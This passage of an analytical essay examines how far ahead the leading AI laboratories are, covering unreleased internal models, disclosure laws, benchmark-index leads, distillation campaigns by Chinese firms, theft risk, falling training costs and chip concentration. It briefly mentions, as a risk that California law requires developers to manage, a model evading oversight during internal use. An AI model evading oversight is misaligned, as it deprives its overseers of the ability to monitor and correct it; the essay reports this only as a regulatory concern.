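Suppose the leader holds its model for 105 days and the follower holds an equally good one for 33. If both models are released on the same day, the companies look tied, although the leader finished 72 days earlier. If the follower instead holds its model longer, the leader looks further ahead than it is.

The review lag has the opposite effect, because anyone who dates a lead from the end of training credits the laboratory with a model its staff can't use yet. For Mythos Preview that error would have been tiny, since the review took a day. The adoption lag distorts estimates based on revenue or user numbers. These figures partly reflect how good a company's models were months ago, and a model that only a few partners can use barely affects them.

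Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks into a single score, its Capabilities Index. But Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch had released no official score for Mythos, so outsiders had to estimate one. Their estimates put the model on the existing trend.

Counting unreleased models can also change the apparent trend. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 put the recent speed-up in the company's progress at 1.7 times, and METR put it at 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. thezvi's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. That conclusion is too strong, because METR's 95 percent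 confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes Anthropic's 1.7.

Safeguards, by contrast, seem to hide little of a released model's general ability. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent on a test of scientific research, and that Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 75.3 percent. Outsiders can therefore use the public version to judge the model's scientific skill fairly well, but not its skill at cyberattacks.

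### What developers must disclose

No law in California, New York or the European Union requires a laboratory to tell the public that its staff have begun using a model better than any it sells. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to regulating internal use directly. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

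They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law exempts the summaries from public-records requests. A developer must publish a report on a new model only when it deploys the model, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before giving it to partners, so that whole period could have fallen between two quarterly summaries.

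The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model meets, or will meet, its threshold for systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets the threshold, and a developer may know this long before release. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also agreed to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model before putting it on the European market. The report must cover how the developer has used the model, including to develop other models. But the Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market, so a laboratory that kept a model entirely for its own research might never have to submit the report.

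New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended this year, it largely follows California's approach, but developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours rather than the 15 days California usually allows.

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports under its own policy, and these too can fall behind its newest models. The August 2026 report covered models as of 15 July, before Models 3 and 4 had finished training. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of that judgement on 5 November, 113 days after the report's cutoff date.

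## How far ahead is the leading laboratory today?

In September 2026, OpenAI's best released model was about seven weeks ahead of Anthropic's and about eight months ahead of any other laboratory's on Epoch AI's index. The seven-week lead is well within the index's margin of error, so Anthropic may have been level or slightly ahead.

### Turning points into weeks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines a model's benchmark results into one score, in which good results on hard benchmarks count for more. Epoch AI infers how hard each benchmark is from the results of all the models tested on it. The scale is arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model can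 complete half the time.

The simplest measure of a lead is the difference between two models' scores on the same date. Dividing it by the yearly rise in the best score converts it into time. Epoch AI estimated that rise at about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly double the earlier pace, so one point is worth

52 ÷ 15 ≈ 3.5 weeks.

A later estimate by Epoch AI, using data from 1 September 2026, is 14 points a year, which makes a point worth 3.7 weeks.

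In a race, the time a rival actually takes to reach the leader's score matters more. The table compares the two measures for every record since o1 that beat the previous one by at least half a point. The lead is measured against the best model any other laboratory had released by the date of the record.

| Record model | Release | Lead in points | Lead converted to weeks | Weeks until a rival matched it |
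|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 17 December 2024 | 7.5 | 26 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 31 March 2025 | 2.0 | 7 | 2 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 2.4 | 8 | 31 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 3.1 | 11 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 2.8 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 2.0 | 7 | 18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 1.2 | 4 | 16 |
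| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 3.6 | 12 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | 5.8 | 20 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | 0.8 | 3 | 12 |

The conversion is fairly accurate on average, giving 11 weeks where rivals took 13, but it is nearly useless for a single model. GPT-5.5 Pro had one of the largest leads in points, and Anthropic matched it in seven weeks. OpenAI's o3 started with less than half that lead and stayed ahead for 31 weeks, though its lead nearly ended after 12, when xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it. A laboratory with a large new lead therefore can't count on keeping it for long, because a rival may have a better model almost ready.

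### Who has led since GPT-4

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026. The median model stayed first for about seven weeks.

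In eight of those 17 changes, OpenAI replaced a model of its own. If consecutive models from the same laboratory count as one stay, the median stay in first place rises to 11 weeks. OpenAI held first place for 80 percent of the time between February 2024 and June 2026, including three stretches of about six or seven months. Google's two stays lasted 16 and 23 days. Anthropic took the lead with Fable 5 in June 2026, for the first time since Claude 3.5 Sonnet two years earlier, ProPakistani reported.

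Some of the changes in the lead may not have happened. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.3 points higher than GPT-4, and Fable 5 scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, but each recent score is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction.

The Decoder suggests that either GPT-4 was exceptionally good for its time or competition has become much fiercer since. Both are probably true. The real lead may also have been longer than a year, because OpenAI held GPT-4 back for seven months. Counting those months, Anthropic was about 19 months behind, minus however long it held back Claude 3 Opus.

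### OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026

In September, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 and Anthropic's best model 165. That two-point gap corresponds to a lead of about seven weeks. Because the scores are rounded to whole numbers, the actual gap could be anywhere from one to three points, or 3.5 to 10 weeks.

The statistical uncertainty is greater. If each score has a 90 percent interval of 3 points either way, and the errors are independent, the interval for the difference is

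√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points either way.

The true gap could then be from 2.2 points in Anthropic's favour to 6.2 in OpenAI's. That would put OpenAI between eight weeks behind and five months ahead. The two models were scored on many of the same tests, so their errors are probably not fully independent, and the real range may be narrower.

Scores also change after a model's release, as Epoch AI adds results and refits the whole index. According to SentiSense's *GPT-6 Astra is cheaper than Anthropic's best, not smarter*, Astra scored 169 on its first day, six points above the previous record of 163, which would have been a lead of 21 weeks. Epoch AI then lowered Astra's score to 167 and gave Anthropic 165, which cut the lead by two-thirds, to two points.

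A different index shows no lead. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, scored Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on both general intelligence and coding. But Astra cost about 40 percent as much per task on the general index, so a customer could get 2.5 times as much work for the same money. Prices don't reveal what a model costs its owner to run, but a laboratory whose running costs were that much lower could get more work done for the same money without a better model.

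Either company could now be ahead, because both replaced these models in November. OpenAI's replacement is GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's is Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes as the company's most capable model for technical work.

### The rest of the field

The gap behind the two leaders is much larger. The table shows each developer's best score in Epoch AI's data to mid-August, except for Anthropic's, which is from September.

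| Developer | Best model | ECI | Points behind Astra | Converted to weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Best model in September | 165 | 2 | 7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 9.7 | 34 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 9.9 | 34 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 10.6 | 37 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 10.8 | 38 |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4 Pro | 155.2 | 11.8 | 41 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 11.8 | 41 |

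Google has since released its first Gemini 4 model, so it is probably closer to the lead than the table suggests. In August, though, the best Chinese model scored slightly higher than any model from Google, xAI or Meta, so the American lead over China comes mostly from two companies.

Every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14 months. The Chinese model Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, 4.4 months after GPT-5.4 Pro, the first American model at its level. In mid-August Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 5 points, equivalent to 18 weeks of progress, and in early September Astra almost doubled that gap. A fair estimate of the current Chinese lag is therefore four to eight months. It is closer to four when a Chinese company has just released a strong model and closer to eight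 when an American company has.

Chinese laboratories have been closer than this to most American ones. In January 2025, R1, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, became the first model from outside OpenAI to match o1-mini. DeepSeek then ranked second in the world by this measure for five weeks, until Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by three months. In May 2026 it raised this estimate to four months, or 8 points, for models released since January. At the usual rate of progress, gaining 8 points would take more than six months. The estimate is only four months partly because the best score among closed models rose unusually fast, by nearly 7 points between December and April.

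The measured gap depends as much on the index as on the method. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index after 3.4 months. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 scored 152.0 in June 2026, seven months after Gemini 3 Pro became the first closed model to do as well.

The longer lag may be closer to the truth. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to do well on benchmarks, which would make the gap look too small. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more generally useful than open ones with similar scores. In the narrower field of cyber tasks, an October 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's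 GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, also a narrow field, open-weight models were about seven months behind.

A model that far behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

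### How much better is the best model than that of six months before?

Christiano's argument requires the best model to be only moderately better than the best one of six months earlier. On the ECI, it usually is. The best score rose by 3.8 points in the first half of 2024 and 12.7 in the second, by 4.8 and 7.6 in the two halves of 2025, and by 7.4 in the first half of 2026. The average is 7.3 points, which would make the time horizon

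2^(7.3/5) ≈ 2.8 times

as long, if 5 points still correspond to a doubling. Someone who owned only the older model could still do a great deal of the same work.

The exception was the second half of 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By the same rule, that half-year's gain of 12.7 points would make the time horizon nearly six times as long. OpenAI was responsible for nearly all of this large gain, but rivals had matched its o1 model by the end of March 2025.

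Progress since then has been steady enough to forecast. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the records from September 2024 to June 2026. The line predicts a score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra, the product of OpenAI's largest training run so far, scored 167. That was about six weeks ahead of the line but within the interval, so it did not clearly break the trend.

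Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was far more abrupt. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent on 24 July, and OpenAI's Astra reached 62.7 percent on 3 September.

This is the kind of jump Yudkowsky expects. The best model in March had almost no skill at these puzzles, so running more copies of it could not have matched Astra. But Anthropic had reached about half of Astra's score six weeks before Astra did, which supports Christiano's argument that a weaker model comes first and that a rival can own it. The results give less support to his argument about how much models improve in six months.

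A jump on one benchmark can also result from steady progress in general ability. Epoch AI describes the relation between the ECI and the score on each benchmark with an S-shaped curve, which is flat near 0 and 100 percent and steep in between. Opus 4.6 has an ECI of 155 and Astra 167. Between them, the odds of success on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.005 to 1.68, a factor of about 334. Spread over 12 points, that is a factor of

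334^(1/12) ≈ 1.6

for each point. A benchmark this steep would go from almost nothing to a clear majority in ten months at the usual pace. The curve passes through both models by construction, so Opus 5 is the only real check on it. With an ECI of 161.6, Opus 5 should have scored 11 percent, but it scored 30. Skill at these puzzles evidently did not just follow general ability, and laboratories may have trained for it once they knew about the test.

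Scores also depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls, for example, what the model remembers between moves. The 62.7 percent comes from the foundation's standard harness, which is the fair basis for comparing companies. OpenAI reports 99.9 percent with a harness that uses its own methods of managing the model's memory. That 37-point gain is larger than the 33-point gap between Astra and Opus 5. MindStudio, which sells software for building AI agents, reports that an earlier OpenAI model rose from about 7.8 to 38 percent when only the harness changed. Such gains require no training, so a laboratory could achieve one within days of having the idea.

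### Leads that the average hides

Two models with similar overall scores can differ greatly at a particular kind of work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems can complete paid freelance projects from start to finish, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that Fable 5 completed 16.1 percent of the projects, Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3 percent. Fable 5 completed more than two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5, although it was less than 4 points ahead on the ECI, a lead of about 13 weeks. Opus 4.8 also completed more projects than GPT-5.5, although its ECI score was a point lower.

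The same two companies were far apart in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 solved 88 percent of that tier and GPT-5.5 about 75 percent. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10 percent.

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cyber tasks, which can reveal a lead in any of those areas. It has no index for AI research, the skill most likely to help a leader extend its lead. A laboratory could be months ahead in AI research and still tie with its rivals on overall score.

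Safeguards may also make Fable 5's results understate what Anthropic's own staff could do. When Fable 5 declines a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, may answer instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8 percent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's tests, and that nobody outside Anthropic could test Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The ECI also leaves out any model that a laboratory is still keeping to itself.

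Models also tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, after which the benchmark can't distinguish good models from better ones. OpenAI reports that Astra solves 98 percent of FrontierMath's tier 4, so even a rival model that was far better at mathematics could score at most two percentage points higher.

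## What lets rivals catch up, and what holds them back?

According to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Google's AI laboratory had about 90 percent as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and Anthropic had about 70 percent. Yet by September 2026, Anthropic had nearly caught up with OpenAI on Epoch AI's index, while Google was about eight months behind. A rival with plenty of chips can still lack the leader's methods, so how closely it follows depends partly on how quickly it obtains them.

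### Papers, people and suppliers

Some of the most useful methods in AI reached everyone at once because their inventors published them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments that compared modern transformers with an older network design. In them, most of the gain in efficiency came from two changes. Google's researchers published the first, the transformer itself, in 2017. Google's subsidiary DeepMind published the second, a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, in 2022.

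If those experiments are right, published ideas help large rivals more than small ones. To reach the same result, the modern transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than the older design in runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. Leading models take more than 10^25 operations to train, so applying these results to them is a large extrapolation.

Companies now publish much less. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data and training method, and gave competition as one reason. DeepSeek still describes its methods in detail, so it may rediscover and publish a technique that an American laboratory has kept secret.

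Staff who change laboratories also take knowledge with them, and California, where most of the American laboratories are based, does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Knowing which experiments failed may be as useful as knowing which succeeded, because experiments use much of a laboratory's research computing and a new employer can avoid repeating the failures.

In 2025 Meta offered top researchers enormous pay packages, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but by August 2026 its best model was only level with DeepSeek's. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, did better. Its models overtook GPT-4 about three years later.

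Sometimes a rival needs only to know that a method works to catch up. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it said that the model's results improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. It did not explain how it had trained the model and hid the full reasoning from users. DeepSeek and Alibaba released previews of reasoning models within eleven weeks. They may already have been working on the idea, but after o1 they could invest in it with much less risk of failure.

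Followers can also rent chips instead of building their own data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, a quarter of Anthropic's total at the end of 2025. Anthropic would have needed about two years to build a new one-gigawatt site.

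### Distillation

A company can also train its model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. The developer sends the stronger model, or teacher, many questions and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar answers. It can also have the teacher grade the student's work, or write out the reasoning behind an answer so that the student learns the steps. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but distilling someone else's model without permission is disputed.

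OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating DeepSeek soon after it released R1 in January 2025, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American models through disguised accounts. The same month, Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models.

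Anthropic has published the most figures. The table combines figures from its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) with figures from its September report as given in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). An exchange is one request and its answer.

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|---|
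| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Before the report | February |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Before the report | February |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Before the report | February |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | September |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | September |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | September |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | June to July 2026 | September |

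If the figures are right, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many requests in that fortnight as in the whole campaign Anthropic had described in February. The companies also reacted quickly to new releases. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of the same practice (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). It had found related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. In October The Information, citing anonymous sources, reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published technical records that would confirm this.

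Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. DeepSeek said in 2025 that the web pages it used to train R1's base model included some text written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not added such text on purpose. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article presented the case against Anthropic and quoted Tian Feng, who called distillation a common technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, one of the seven companies Anthropic later named. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation was standard practice and that they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments.

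None of this shows how much the student models gained. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, Alibaba collected about 150 billion tokens, or 1 percent of the 15 trillion a large pretraining run might use. That is too little to replace pretraining but a lot for the later stages of training. At Anthropic's list price of $25 per million output tokens, it would have cost less than $4 million. Some of the exchanges may have had another purpose. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot passed off the answers as its own model's.

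Distillation can save much computation in favourable cases. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability for 3 percent of the training computation. But its developers had the teacher's full output, including the probability it assigned to each possible word, whereas a company that buys answers from a rival normally sees only the text.

A model distilled from another also tends to end up about as capable as the original, and by then the leader may have a stronger one. Anthropic says Alibaba copied Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In August Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored just above Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's index, but Anthropic's Fable 5 was already well ahead of both. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, says distillation can preserve selected skills but can't reproduce everything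 a leading model does.

Leaders can make distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. Z.ai reportedly tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, found the model's defences too strong and went back to Opus 4.6. But according to the sources in the October reports, Anthropic's measures pushed the Chinese companies towards OpenAI, whose defences were weaker. A laboratory can't protect its lead over the rest of the field if another laboratory's equally good model is easy to copy.

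### Theft

Stealing the model would save even more time. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, so a model's size is not much protection.

No leading laboratory has announced that it lost its best model this way. The publicly known thefts involved information about how companies build their systems. In 2023 a hacker read discussions of OpenAI's technology on an internal forum but did not reach the systems that held its models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was secretly working with Chinese companies.

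A rival that stole a trained model could use it immediately if it had enough chips to run it, though it might not know how to train the model's successor. By contrast, after Soviet spies stole a bomb design, their country still needed years to produce the plutonium.

### Catching up gets cheaper

Even a rival that copies nothing benefits from training its model later, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Researchers disagree widely about how fast it falls, partly because they measure different things.

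Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to match a level of performance that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement that better algorithms make to the best model anyone could train. Catch-up progress is probably faster, because a follower can train on the outputs of the leader's model and knows that its goal is achievable. Frontier progress is also harder to measure, because it requires estimating how well an old method would have worked at a scale where nobody tried it.

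*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho, gives the lowest of the main estimates. It measured how much smaller a model and its dataset could become each year while predicting text equally well, and found that the computation needed for pretraining fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. It looked only at pretraining, so it missed the gains from reinforcement learning and most of those from distillation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects other estimates of three to four times a year but questions what they measure.

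Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark results instead. They assumed that a model's ability C depends on its training computation F as

C = k × ln F + b,

where b stands for the quality of its algorithms and data. The constant k says how much ability extra computation buys, and they estimated it from models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed level of ability fell by a factor of

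e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from only three families of models. One family alone gives a factor of 4 and another gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Ho and Denain's team left out distilled models because they wanted to isolate the effect of a model's own final training run.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes distilled models, which is the better choice for estimating how fast a follower can catch up. For each level of ability, its author looked for the least training computation any model had needed to reach it, and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was nearly 60. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the computation of a model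 the company had released seven and a half months earlier and still outperformed it, a rate of roughly 40 times a year. The author's overall guess was a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depended on large, inefficient models such as Llama 3.1 and Grok 3. The author left them out and still got a median of 16× per year and an average of 44×, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Two other objections still stand. Newer developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, and reasoning models need less training computation because they use more each time they run. The fall in training computation therefore overstates how much easier the follower's work has become. Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, which includes reinforcement learning and other later stages,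 is about 10× per year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×.

The table shows the delay that each estimate implies. If the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, a rival with 1/R of the leader's computation will have enough to train the leader's model after 12 × ln R ÷ ln g months. This assumes that the rival's chip supply stays constant, and it excludes training time.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Delay with half the computation | Delay with a tenth |
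|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20 times | 2.8 months | 9 months |
| MIRI, highest headline figure | 60 times | 2.0 months | 7 months |

All the estimates assume that methods improve at the same rate for everyone. Parker Whitfill, an economist, has criticised Ho's earlier work for assuming that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time, and Epoch AI accepts that this could have made the estimated rate as much as nine times too fast. A rival that copies well may catch up in a few months, while one with the same chips but worse methods may need much longer.

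### Building on the leader's model

Suppose a laboratory pays for three generations of models, each of which does much of the work of building the next. A rival with access to the third could use it to build the fourth without having paid for the first three. If the rival were quick enough, it could even overtake the laboratory. On this argument, AI that speeds up AI research doesn't automatically protect the lead of whoever has it first.

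Price would not prevent a follower from renting AI workers. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million tokens, a worker that writes 288,000 tokens a day would cost $14.40 a day. Renting 100,000 of them would cost $1.4 million a day, or about $530 million a year, plus the cost of what they read. By comparison, OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. The follower would still need its own chips to run the experiments and train the new model.

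To hold rivals back, the leader can keep its best model to itself and sell a weaker version. It could also sell models that are good at only one kind of work, or limit how much each customer can use. It can also refuse particular customers, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. Apart from one case of distillation, all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved models below its Fable and Mythos class, so rivals have mostly been working with Anthropic's older technology.

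Older models are still useful for research. Infobae reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and to study network designs and environments for reinforcement learning. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies bought access through resellers, one of which controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Withholding a model from everyone works better than selling it to everyone except competitors, but the lab gives up the revenue.

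### Chips and money

A few companies control most of the world's AI chips. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power five American laboratories were using at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents. The shares are based on an assumed worldwide total of 16 million H100 equivalents in use.

| Laboratory | H100 equivalents | 90 percent interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
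| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

Together they used less than 40 percent of the total, but ownership is more concentrated. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, though much of it serves cloud customers and other parts of the company. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024. That leaves at most 29 percent for all other owners, including those in China and other American companies. Chinese companies can use more than they own by renting chips abroad.

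A better model brings in revenue that pays for more chips, which reinforces the concentration of computing power. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in two years. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies together started with 20 percent of the world's computing power and theirs grew a third faster than the world total, they would have about 80 percent within five years. They could not keep outgrowing the total for much longer, because there would be little left for them to take.

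Anthropic is close to Christiano's case of a rival with half the money, and so far it has been a strong competitor. It reportedly spent a little over 40 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025, yet it had roughly caught up with OpenAI by mid-2026.

The United States tries to limit Chinese companies' supply of chips through export controls, and it announced further restrictions on 16 November 2026. According to the table of delays, halving a rival's computation delays it by two to eight months. Distillation weakens this effect, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions against companies that practise it on an industrial scale. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for the controls, because a company needs advanced chips to extract and use another model's abilities in bulk. Anthropic also says that Chinese progress depends "in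 significant part" on American models, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic's figures nor the American agencies' accusations measure how much.

### Secrets, data and users

Secrecy protects a lead best when the valuable knowledge is hard to see in the finished product. Much of the recent progress in training may depend on such knowledge. Epoch AI suspects that most of it comes from better data, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data, including the simulated tasks they use for reinforcement learning. A rival can read about a new network design in a paper, but it has to build or buy its own tasks.

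Some of the sellers supply several laboratories, so this advantage also spreads to rivals. Surge AI, which provides training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. But a laboratory can lose a shared supplier to a competitor. Scale AI also worked for many of the leading companies until 2025, when Meta bought 49 percent of it and Google and OpenAI reportedly began to withdraw.

A large user base is harder to copy. About a billion people use OpenAI's products, and the company can learn from their requests what people want and where its models fail. But a rival can use distillation to get some of the benefit of this data without seeing it, because the data have already shaped the answers OpenAI's models give.

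Export controls and the cost of chips don't stop a rival that already has as much computing power as the leader, but it still has to discover the leader's secrets, assemble equally good data and do without the leader's unreleased models. Google's position in the summer of 2026 suggests that catching up can take months even for a very rich company, though part of Google's gap came from its choice of what to release, since its highest-scoring model at the time was from its smaller and cheaper Flash line. A poorer rival faces the same obstacles and also lacks chips. Distillation, cheaper training or even theft may give it a model as good as the leader's, but with a tenth of the computing power it can run only a tenth as many copies.

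## Can the leader afford to stop and test?

OpenAI paused some of its most important training twice in 2026, for 25 days in total. In November it released a model that beat Anthropic's latest on OpenAI's own tests, so the pauses did not leave the company far behind. Whether a leader can stop for longer without losing its lead depends on what its rivals do. In economic models of races, a leader can slow down safely if the follower is so far behind that it gives up, or if the follower will slow down too.

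### When a follower gives up

Economists who study races have mostly studied races for patents. In the simplest model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), two companies pay a fixed cost for each month of research. A company's chance of making the discovery in any month rises with its experience. The winner takes the whole prize, which is large enough to pay for one company's research but not for both companies'.

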